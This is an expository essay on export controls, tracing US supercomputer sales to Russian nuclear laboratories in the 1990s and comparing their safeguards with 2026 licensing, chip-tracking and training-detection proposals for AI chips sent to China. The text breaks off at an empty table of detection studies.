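Published ratings for the four Silicon Graphics servers range from 4,400 to 9,000 MTOPS, partly because some describe one server and others describe all four. The CTP formula, with its coefficient of 0.75 for each processor after the first, explains most of the difference. Silicon Graphics sold a similar machine with 16 processors to China that year, rated at about 6,000 MTOPS. This implies a rating per processor of:

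6,000 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.75) ≈ 490 MTOPS

If the Russian servers used the same processors, their ratings would have been:

| Configuration | Calculated MTOPS | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 4 processors, as delivered | 1,590 | None |
| Server with 8 processors, as delivered | 3,060 | None |
| Server expanded to 12 processors | 4,530 | 4,400 (Risk Report) |
| All 24 delivered processors in one cluster | 8,940 | About 9,000 (GAO) |

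The calculated and published figures agree closely, so the 4,400 figure probably describes a single server after expansion, although Diamond gives it as the total for all four. The laboratory could expand the servers by adding processors that were not themselves subject to export control.

GAO added that Russia's other reported purchases could raise the total to about 14,000 MTOPS. But the IBM computers went to the other laboratory, so that figure was probably a total for two sites, not the speed of any one system.

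Estimates of the 16 IBM computers' combined performance also differ. Milhollin's second *Testimony* (1997), given in November, cites The New York Times and puts them at about 275 MTOPS each and 3,300 together. The formula gives 275 × (1 + 15 × 0.75), or about 3,370. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* gives 10,000, about three times as high, which may come from Mikhailov's description.

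At 275 MTOPS, each IBM computer was far below the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in Russia. The two smaller Silicon Graphics servers were probably far below it too. The sales were still illegal without a licence, because a separate rule required one for any computer that an exporter knew, or had reason to believe, would be used in work on nuclear explosives. The IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in almost exactly those terms.

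It is less clear how much the laboratories gained. GAO thought it unlikely that they had previously had anything faster than about 3,500 MTOPS, and said their best machines might have been considerably slower. Mikhailov claimed a tenfold improvement, while Milhollin estimated a fourfold improvement or more. The Energy Department's estimate was lower, but according to Milhollin it assumed that the laboratory would take nearly all the Pentium computers off its designers' desks and link them together. He was right that the laboratory was unlikely to do this, but his own figure assumed fully expanded servers. The eight-processor servers, as delivered, were about 30% slower than fully expanded ones.

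### Penalties

IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts on 31 July 1998. It paid the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per count, and a civil penalty of $171,000. The civil penalty equals the maximum for 17 computers if 16 shipped before 23 October 1996, when the limit rose from $10,000 to $11,000 per violation, and one shipped afterwards.

The criminal fine was about four times the revenue from the sales and about three-quarters of all criminal fines for export violations in fiscal year 1998, according to figures in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Enforcement*. The civil penalty was small because Congress had let the Export Administration Act lapse. The act had allowed penalties of up to $100,000 per violation for items controlled on national security grounds.

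Silicon Graphics settled in January 2003, more than six years after its sale. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay a $1 million fine and a $182,000 civil penalty. The civil penalty also covered shipments to other countries.

| Party | Criminal fine | Civil penalty | Export ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM East Europe/Asia | $8.5 million | $171,000 | Two years, suspended |
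| Silicon Graphics | $1 million | $182,000 | Three years, Russia only, suspended |
| Jet Info Systems International, Dallas | None | $40,000 | Two years, suspended |
| Alexander Zisman, Moscow | None | $20,000 | Five years, in force |

The last two parties settled without admitting or denying the charges. The Bureau of Export Administration alleged that the Dallas company had sent both IBM shipments from the Netherlands to Russia. It also alleged that Zisman, as Ofort's representative, had arranged transport for the seventeenth computer. The bureau addressed its letter to Zisman at Jet Info Systems in Moscow. Zisman's ban was the only one that took effect.

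The suspended bans came with conditions. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998), for two years the IBM subsidiary needed permission to deal with nuclear or military buyers. During that time it also could not use the standing permission for computers, though it could apply for licences instead. Silicon Graphics accepted similar limits on its Russian business for three years, including a ban on repairing computers for nuclear or military users without the bureau's consent.

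### Russia's refusal and the agreement of 1999

The US government tried to get the IBM computers back. In October 1997 an IBM spokesman said the company had tried to recall them and had ended its relationship with its "overseas reseller" when the reseller refused to cooperate. A spokesman for the Russian ministry said Russia had bought the equipment through the usual channels and there was "really nothing to talk about". Both statements appear in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997).

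Russia also maintained that during the test ban negotiations American officials had promised it access to supercomputers if it signed. State Department spokesman James Rubin denied that anyone had made such a commitment and said the United States had offered only unclassified scientific exchanges. He warned that the United States would tighten export controls on Russia if it refused to cooperate, but he also said Russia might be allowed to keep the machines if it could show that their use was not military.

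When the subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998, Russia still refused to return the 16 computers, even though Vice President Al Gore had raised the matter. Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* reports that Russia said it did not know where the seventeenth was. That machine was an SP, the type of computer that Mikhailov had boasted his ministry owned. Some accounts give 16 computers and others 17 because the press and diplomats discussed the first consignment of 16, while the court also counted the later machine.

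On 30 September 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced an agreement on the 16 computers. Arms Control Today reported that they had moved from the weapons laboratory in Sarov to a civilian "open computing center". Rubin had suggested a similar outcome two years earlier. The agreement did not account for the seventeenth computer or cover the servers at Chelyabinsk-70. By then the 16 machines had been in Russia for three years, long enough for the laboratory to have done a good deal of work on them. They were also becoming less important, because the limit for civilian buyers in Russia was rising to 12,300 MTOPS.

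### The sale to the Chinese Academy of Sciences

In the spring of 1996, before its Russian sale, Silicon Graphics had shipped a larger computer to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also without a licence. A World Bank loan paid for the 16-processor machine, which was rated at about 6,000 MTOPS. It became the centrepiece of the academy's new computer network centre, according to the Risk Report's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*. A Silicon Graphics executive said the company was "very comfortable" with the sale and had not needed a licence.

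The sale was legal only if the academy counted as a civilian buyer, and the academy was hard to classify. It was China's main body for civilian science, but Chinese government publications credited some of its many institutes with military projects. In the 1970s the academy had helped to develop the flight computer of the DF-5, a missile that could reach American cities. Other institutes in the academy had worked on heat shields for warheads and guidance for torpedoes. At a hearing in April 1997, Representative Duncan Hunter argued that the distinction meant little, because the Russian or Chinese military could demand time on any civilian agency's computer (Odessey, *U.S. Supercomputer Sale to Russia Raises Alarm in Congress*, 1997).

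Silicon Graphics planned to expand the computer to 36 processors, which would have raised its rating above 13,000 MTOPS. Johnston, citing congressional testimony from June 1997, describes a system at the academy with about 32 processors. Under the formula, 32 processors would rate about 11,900 MTOPS, well above the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers, so the system would have needed a licence whatever the academy's status.

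The government never charged Silicon Graphics over the academy sale. The civil charges it brought in 2001 included only one concerning China, for shipping a smaller computer in October 1998 without notifying the government. Officials may have accepted that the academy was a civilian buyer, or doubted that they could prove otherwise. A careful exporter would have recognised Chelyabinsk-70 as a weapons laboratory, but could have read the rule either way for the academy.

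### Ignorance and the "dishonor system"

Silicon Graphics said it had not known what Chelyabinsk-70 was. Edward McCracken, its chief executive, admitted "errors in judgment" in not asking the right questions before the sale, and told a reporter that the company had been naive. Another manager said the company had not known that the buyer belonged to the atomic energy ministry. Milhollin called this a fairy tale. He argued that the deal looked like a deliberate violation, and that the "dishonor system" had rewarded the company for looking away.

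His evidence of deliberate wrongdoing was weaker than he claimed. He argued that Silicon Graphics knew where the computers were going because its memorandum of 15 January gave the institute's official name. The memorandum shows that the company knew the name, but not that anyone who approved the sale connected the name with nuclear weapons.

The 2001 charges are stronger evidence against the company. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) alleged that Silicon Graphics had used the same standing permission three times to ship processors for Israel's Ministry of Defense, in April 1996 and January 1997. The ministry's name was enough to identify it as a military buyer. McCracken had promised in February 1997 to overhaul the company's procedures for Russia, but the bureau also alleged that the company failed to report or give notice of shipments to the United Arab Emirates in 1998 and Qatar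 in 2000. The pattern suggests that the company treated the permission as its normal way of exporting and seldom checked whether a sale qualified. It does not settle whether anyone meant to arm a Russian laboratory, but the law did not require proof of that, because it treated an exporter with reason to know as knowing.

IBM's subsidiary could not claim ignorance, because it had negotiated with Arzamas-16 for more than a year and had tried to get a licence for it. Prosecutors accepted that the parent company had done nothing wrong, since the subsidiary had told it the computers were for oil research. But IBM itself had filed the licence application for Arzamas-16 that February. A compliance officer who knew this might have questioned a large Russian order for the same family of computers a few months later and checked who owned Ofort.

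Milhollin's charge about incentives does not depend on his view of the company's motives. According to the Risk Report, Hewlett-Packard and IBM had orders for similar computers from Chelyabinsk-70, but they applied for licences, waited for months and could not sell. Silicon Graphics sold its computers without applying for a licence. It eventually paid a penalty of $1.18 million, less than twice the price of the computers. For a seller who expects to make $200,000 on such a sale, a penalty of that size outweighs the profit only if the chance of getting caught is above about 17%. This calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, which may have mattered more to Silicon Graphics. But no official routinely looked at unlicensed sales in 1996, and Milhollin was probably right that this one would have stayed hidden if Mikhailov had not boasted about it.

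The Commerce Department shared the blame. Milhollin testified that in early 1996 the government's nuclear experts had asked it to send computer makers a list of sensitive sites in Russia and China. The department refused, saying that American policy was not to name such sites in friendly countries. Yet its export bureau had already described Chelyabinsk-70 as a weapons developer in its directory. Sending the companies a list would have taken little effort, and Silicon Graphics would then have had no excuse for the sale.

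### Failed screening and failed safeguards

A list would not have stopped IBM's subsidiary. Officials had already correctly rejected Arzamas-16 as a buyer, and the subsidiary evaded that decision by selling on paper to a different customer, Ofort. The ten-day notices that Congress introduced in response would have alerted the government to the larger Silicon Graphics servers. But the IBM computers rated only about 275 MTOPS each, and even if someone had filed a notice for them, it would have named Ofort as the buyer.

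Neither case shows what would have happened at a laboratory that had accepted a safeguard plan. Chelyabinsk-70 had made no commitments to the US government, so its staff did not have to falsify usage logs or get forbidden programs past a guard. GAO made a similar point in April 1997, saying that the United States had a better chance of devising a plan to detect misuse if the exporter applied for a licence.

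Many safeguard plans relied on the exporter's representatives to supervise a machine and report problems. In the IBM sale, an IBM employee helped to install the computers at Arzamas-16 and could see exactly where they had gone, yet the seventeenth computer followed three months later.

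## Which safeguards AI chip licences contain today

The safeguard plan is still part of American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, as it stood in August 2026, requires anyone applying to export a high-performance computer to a tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, to enclose a plan signed by the end user. The requirement also covers parts that would upgrade a computer already in one of these countries.

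The next two paragraphs of the supplement cover AI chips and do not mention a safeguard plan. Under them, an exporter provides the shipment's total computing power and a purchase order, which generally sets the quantity Commerce will license. The supplement does not define "high-performance computer", so an exporter of complete AI servers might also have to supply a plan, while an exporter of loose chips probably would not. The January 2026 rule that opened the Chinese market to faster chips does not include a safeguard plan among its conditions.

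### The January 2026 rule for China

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design chips that data centres use to train and run AI models. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's default was to refuse licences to export the better ones to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

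A chip qualifies if it moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from its memory and has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a peak rating, like the old CTP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion, for a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. AI programs mostly use such short numbers, but APP, the measure that still applies to supercomputers, excludes operations on them. It would therefore leave out most of what makes these chips valuable.

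Several conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders in the United States or take up factory capacity needed for them. Exports of each model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to users in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that this would let China buy just under a million H200s, which implies American shipments of about two million. The cap is based on all American shipments since the model went on sale, so it still includes H200s that have since been retired. The institute says American data centres are already retiring theirs.

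An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States. This is stricter than the CTP system, under which an official could often rely on a sales brochure. The test confirms what the hardware can do but doesn't show how the buyer will use it. Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a 25% tariff on chips that would otherwise go straight from Taiwan to China.

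### The old plan and the new conditions

The remaining conditions cover the same ground as a safeguard plan. The table compares them with the standard plan of 2008.

| | Standard safeguard plan | H200-class chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | Buyer, in a signed plan | Exporter, partly on information from the buyer |
| Permitted use | Only the activities Commerce approved | Anything except military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses |
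| User screening | Security staff approve each user; nationals of six countries barred | Buyer describes how it screens customers; prohibited parties barred |
| Remote access | None to run programs, unless Commerce allows it | Allowed; exporter lists cloud users linked to eight countries |
| Results of the computing | Users may retrieve stored data remotely | Cloud providers may not pass trained models to undisclosed users without permission |
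| Resale and movement | Written permission needed | New licence needed, with refusal presumed |
| Logs | Kept for two years | No requirement for usage logs |
| Inspection | Buyer admits officials at short notice | No right of entry; Commerce may check the exporter's statements by any method |
| Penalties | Plan mentions only loss of a user's password; export law also applied | Export law, with much higher maximum penalties |

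The biggest change in the text of the rule is in the permitted uses, although individual licences can carry further conditions, which Commerce does not normally publish. The old plan confined the buyer to the approved work, so any unexpected program was a violation. Under the current rule, a Chinese company with H200s can train a language model one week and design drugs the next, provided that no prohibited user or use is involved. An unexpected program on its chips would therefore not show a violation unless someone established whom the program was for.

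The rule covers remote users in more detail than the old plan did because renting chips over the internet is now an ordinary business. The exporter must list any intended cloud users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is there. The exporter gets these names from the buyer, so a user with a registered office in Singapore and a concealed Chinese owner would stay off the list unless the buyer identified and reported the owner.

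The clause on trained models has no equivalent in the old plan. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other chips. If the buyer or user is a cloud provider, the exporter must verify that the provider will not transfer weights trained on the licensed chips to users not disclosed in the application. Read literally, the clause would stop a cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download. Officials could notice a public release without visiting China, but they would still have to show which chips had trained the model.

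Even without a logging rule, cloud companies already meter their customers' use to bill them, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, and they can cut off access at any time. In 1996 the Commerce Department had to make buyers create usage records. Today it could ask cloud companies for records they already keep, but the January rule gives it no express right to see them.

Penalties have risen the most. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of more than $300,000, whichever is greater. For the IBM sales to Arzamas-16, that maximum would have been at least $4.2 million instead of $171,000. The higher penalties matter most to companies with American assets or staff, since a Chinese buyer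 with neither mainly risks losing future supplies.

### Nearly 880,000 chips

The first figures on how officials applied these conditions came from Congress. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of licence records for Nvidia and AMD. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies asked to send 3.4 million chips and Commerce approved 879,868, or about 26%. Commerce granted the approvals from December 2025, shortly before the rule appeared, to May 2026.

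AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together, these companies account for nearly a third of the approved chips, and all four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The approvals did not necessarily break the rule, because the exporter has to certify that the buyer is not a military end user under the Commerce regulations, which are separate from the Defense Department's list. The department added some of the buyers to that list only after Commerce had approved their licences.

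Other agencies apparently had less influence than the procedure suggests. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. In 1998, one agency's written objection was enough to turn a supercomputer notice into a licence application. The bureau had also expected the rule to create little paperwork, estimating 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work for applicants, or about 17 minutes per application.

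Few of the chips had arrived by the summer. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), and the released entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). China was also limiting the trade. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had gone ahead, but that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which still presumes refusal for Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

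So there is hardly any evidence yet on whether buyers keep to the conditions. There is already evidence on how well officials screened them.

### Empty offices and middlemen

Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) reported in November that Chinese companies with American approval for Nvidia chips had empty offices (*ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish translation of a New York Times investigation). One of these companies was New Matrix, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, the same investigation found unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military.

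The blogger Mark (2026), in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, summarises the committee's records slightly differently, listing New Matrix and a second company, Maginfra, among the firms that could install the chips in Chinese data centres. If so, they may have been middlemen, as Ofort was in the IBM sale to Arzamas-16. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called them possible fronts for smuggling. The risk of diversion had been rated "low" in every application.

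An American official could have discovered the empty office by visiting before the approval. In 1994, GAO had already criticised the shortage of such checks. The empty office does not prove that anyone meant to divert the chips, since a new company may have no staff yet.

Chips also reach China without a licence, and this trade depends even more on intermediaries. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to a Chinese-language summary of an NBC report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). The department had previously described several cases in which a seller supplied chips to one company and the chips then went on to China. In June the Commerce Department said it had closed a possible loophole for sending advanced chips through third countries to countries under an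 American arms embargo.

American officials are also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress about it in early December. Mark reports that Huang admitted some of Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China but said he had not known of Megaspeed's alleged part in it. The head of Silicon Graphics gave a similar answer about Chelyabinsk-70 in 1997. The sums are now much larger. The three people charged in March allegedly moved equipment worth more than a thousand times as much as what IBM's subsidiary sold to Arzamas-16.

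### Tracking where a chip is

Many of the proposed remedies would have the chip report its own location. In one method, a chip answers a signal from a trusted computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200

If the answer comes back in 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but not nearer. Beijing is some 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. A smuggler could pass it off as being in a Singapore data centre only if a different chip answered in its place.

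The Institute for Security and Technology's working group called this "coarse but useful", with a precision of a few hundred miles. It saw location signals mainly as a way to direct scarce investigators to chips that stop sending them or turn up in the wrong country. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 Georgetown University report, also treats location verification as an aid to enforcement against large-scale smuggling. Nvidia has written software that can indicate the country where a chip is running, but in February 2026 it appeared to work only on Blackwell chips, which would exclude the H200s that the United States is licensing for China.

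No law required any of this in early December 2026. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*), and by November it was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators were considering for the annual defence act. The draft would let the Commerce Department choose among location signals, site visits and company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

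The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democrat co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. They did not put this in writing, and Foster has an interest in the answer. The three security companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill also have an interest, since they develop location technology. But Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible.

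The choice of method matters more, because the act would add little to the promises exporters already make if Commerce accepted statements from companies. The draft also provides for "periodic" audits at the approved address. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that a site that knows when inspectors are coming can move things out first. The standard supercomputer safeguard plan dealt with this problem by requiring buyers to admit officials at short notice. Commerce would have up to a year after the act became law to require any mechanism.

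Location tracking would be most useful against smuggling into China from other countries. It would be less useful for chips licensed for China, because they are supposed to be there and a signal accurate to a few hundred miles could not distinguish the buyer's building in Beijing from a military institute across the city.

### Verifying use inside China

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the January rule, Kessler argued that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. The conditions have some practical force. Large cloud companies keep detailed records of their customers, and a company that expects to need more chips next year has a reason not to be caught breaking the rules.

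The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that verifying end use in China is "structurally very difficult" because buyers can move chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military industry. It also concluded that the licence conditions matter less than whether anyone can audit compliance with them.

For example, a Chinese cloud company could rent 1,000 licensed chips to a logistics firm that it has screened and that is on the exporter's list. The firm could then use the chips to plan supply routes for the army. The chips would still be in the right building, with a listed user. Only the firm's contracts, or the programs and data on the chips, would reveal the violation, and the rule gives American officials no right to see any of these.

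Adding such a right might not help, because China would have to agree to it. Its government insisted on controlling American visits to supercomputers in 1998, and it has less need to compromise now. Beijing has reportedly made some chip imports conditional on buying a larger share of Chinese chips and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. The institute warns that closer monitoring increases Chinese fears of espionage and gives companies another reason to switch to domestic suppliers. Once they have switched, the United States can no longer pressure them by threatening to withhold the next shipment. India raised a similar objection to American staff in its computer room, but it had fewer alternatives in 1986 than China has today.

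The evidence so far favours the institute's position. The government has explained what buyers must promise, but not how it would detect a broken promise.

### Data centres outside China

Conditions are easier to enforce in countries that welcome American inspectors. The institute's working group thought it "quite doable" to require overseas data centres to screen their users, keep the chips at approved sites and submit to audits, because an exporter can attach these terms to the sale.

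The United States started to build such a system in 2024, when the Commerce Department extended its validated end-user programme to data centres. This came closer to a safeguard plan than any other recent arrangement. Officials would examine a foreign data centre once, including its security and customers, and American suppliers could then ship to it without a licence for each sale. In return, the operator had to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

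In January 2025 the Biden administration made validated data centres part of a worldwide licensing system that also capped the computing power most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. In August 2026 the supplement that contains the safeguard plan still included instructions on how to apply for countries with a "per-country TPP allocation".

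The Trump administration has since negotiated terms with individual buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement did not specify those requirements, so outsiders cannot compare them clause by clause with a safeguard plan.

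Congress has considered broader rules. By February 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to computing that foreigners rent over the internet. The Foreign Affairs Committee had also voted 42 to 2 for a bill on licences for exporting, re-exporting or transferring certain chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

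On the day it announced the end of the Biden rule, the Commerce Department issued a policy statement on AI training. It warned that an exporter may need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud company if the exporter knows that the company will use them to train AI models for a Chinese customer and that the models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same could apply if a data centre that already had the chips began such work. The statement set no limit on model size or the amount of computing. The licence requirement depended on what the exporter knew about the customer's plans, as it did under the 1996 rules when Silicon Graphics sold its servers to Chelyabinsk-70.

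## Whether a licence could limit AI training

The published American licence terms restrict who may use AI chips and for what, but they do not limit how much training a buyer may do. Suppose a licence for 10,000 H200s carried an invented condition: no training run above 10²⁵ operations. At its peak, an H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Programs never keep a chip fully busy, so assume 40% of the peak. In 30 days the cluster would perform:

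10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

A single run on all the chips would break the condition on the 29th day. The 4,000 chips approved for BYD would take 72 days to reach the limit. Tencent's 150,000 chips would take less than two days if the company connected them all.

Supercomputer logs showed how long a program ran but not which problem it was solving. Similar logs would be better suited to checking a limit on AI training, because the limit would be on the amount of computing. An inspector would still have to know which jobs were training and which belonged to the same training run.

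### The old safeguards and the new condition

| Safeguard | What it would detect | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site staff | Extra chips, unfamiliar people | What the chips are computing | Salaries, and the host's fear of espionage |
| Program inspection | A run planned above the limit | Earlier training elsewhere, later changes to the program | Expert time, exposure of trade secrets |
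| Approved users | Outsiders with accounts | An approved user who exceeds the limit | Identity checks on every customer |
| Usage logs | Chip time for each user and job | One run divided among sites or owners | Small, since cloud companies already meter use |
| No upgrades | Added chips | A longer run on the same chips | The buyer needs permission to grow |
| Remote-access limits | Outsiders running programs | Staff running programs for outsiders | Much of a cloud company's business |

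Program inspection would work better than it did for weapons. Physicists could disguise a weapons calculation by rescaling its numbers, but the settings of an ordinary training program reveal the size of the run. Processing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, this takes about twice as much computation again. The total is therefore:

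operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just inside the limit. The inspector could work this out before the run started, as the 1996 safeguards required for large calculations. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the condition would have to state which parameters count. The buyer would also have to show outsiders its training methods, which AI companies guard closely.

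On-site staff would be expensive. Staffing one post round the clock takes about five people. If buyers divided the nearly 880,000 chips approved for China among sites of 10,000, one post at each of the 88 sites would take 440 people. The staff could count chips and watch who came in, but servers look much the same whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

Staff with access to the company's systems could learn far more. The American AI company Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and let them see internal systems and data. Anthropic is volunteering this access, and a Chinese company is unlikely to give American officials the same.

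A ban on upgrades would limit how fast buyers could train a model, but not the total computation they could use. A site with 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days, so the licence would also need a limit on time or cumulative operations. Limits on remote access would stop outsiders from using the chips directly, but the buyer's own staff could still train a model for them.

### What one site's log reveals

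A basic log records only chip time. The 30-day run uses 7.2 million chip-hours, which correspond to 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 20% of peak speed and 1.6 × 10²⁵ at 60%. Only the higher figure breaks the condition, so the log would also have to record what share of peak speed the chips reached. An inspector could assume full speed, but a 10,000-chip cluster would then be treated as having used up its allowance after 12 days.

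The condition would also have to specify how to count operations in different number formats. Nvidia's older A100 chip, for example, performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

Dividing the work changes the log much more:

| Arrangement of the same run | Use of chips in one log | Operations in that log |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 10,000 for 30 days | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
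| Two owners, one after the other | 10,000 for 15 days | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Ten sites at the same time | 1,000 for 30 days | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |

Only the first log shows a violation. Some members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group drew the same conclusion about cloud computing. If a company could split a run across about ten clusters, monitoring might have to start at a tenth of the size that officials wanted to control. In this example that threshold would be 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 chips perform in less than three days, so monitoring would cover much ordinary work.

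An inspector who suspected a divided run would need evidence from outside the logs. Sites that train one model together have to keep exchanging results, so records of network traffic might reveal them. But two owners who train it one after the other need to transfer only the partly trained model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes, which is a small transfer for a data centre.

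The institute's group expected that cloud providers would have to compare accounts' timing, payment details and patterns of use, which would mostly affect lawful customers such as researchers and start-ups. Some members replied that a well-chosen threshold would still apply mainly to very large clusters.

### When training consists mostly of inference

A condition on training also works only if an inspector can recognise training, which used to be easier. In pretraining, the first stage, a model processes a huge amount of text and the program adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. Inference only runs the model forwards, without changing its parameters.

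Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, also involves inference. The model attempts a problem many times, another program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, the same kind of computation as answering a customer's question.

Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length for every one it trains on. Generating each attempt takes one unit of computation, and the forward and backward passes for training on the selected one take three. Generating the attempts, which is inference, then accounts for 10 of the 13 units, or 77%. If the whole process used 10²⁵ operations, a meter that counted only the parameter updates would show 2.3 × 10²⁴.

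The developer could also generate the attempts at one site and update the model at another. Even a perfect detector at the first site would then detect only inference. The condition would therefore have to count inference done for training, and the inspector would have to find out where the model's answers went.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because models now become more capable when they use more computing to answer. It found no comprehensive framework for governing inference computing.

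### Detecting training from outside the program

Researchers have tested whether AI training can be detected from a chip's physical behaviour, without reading the buyer's programs or data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. They then trained a classifier to distinguish AI training from other work. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect the disguised runs.

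A buyer who controls the software could falsify the chip's own readings, so for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Training stood out mainly because of the drop in power when the program updates the parameters. They also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

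Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a power meter for a whole data centre could detect AI training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle, and a meter that takes two readings a second can detect the pattern. Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data because companies do not share measurements from real data centres.

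In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 doing only the permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. Auditors at the New Delhi weather centre could have used the same principle.

| Study | Ordinary conditions | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|
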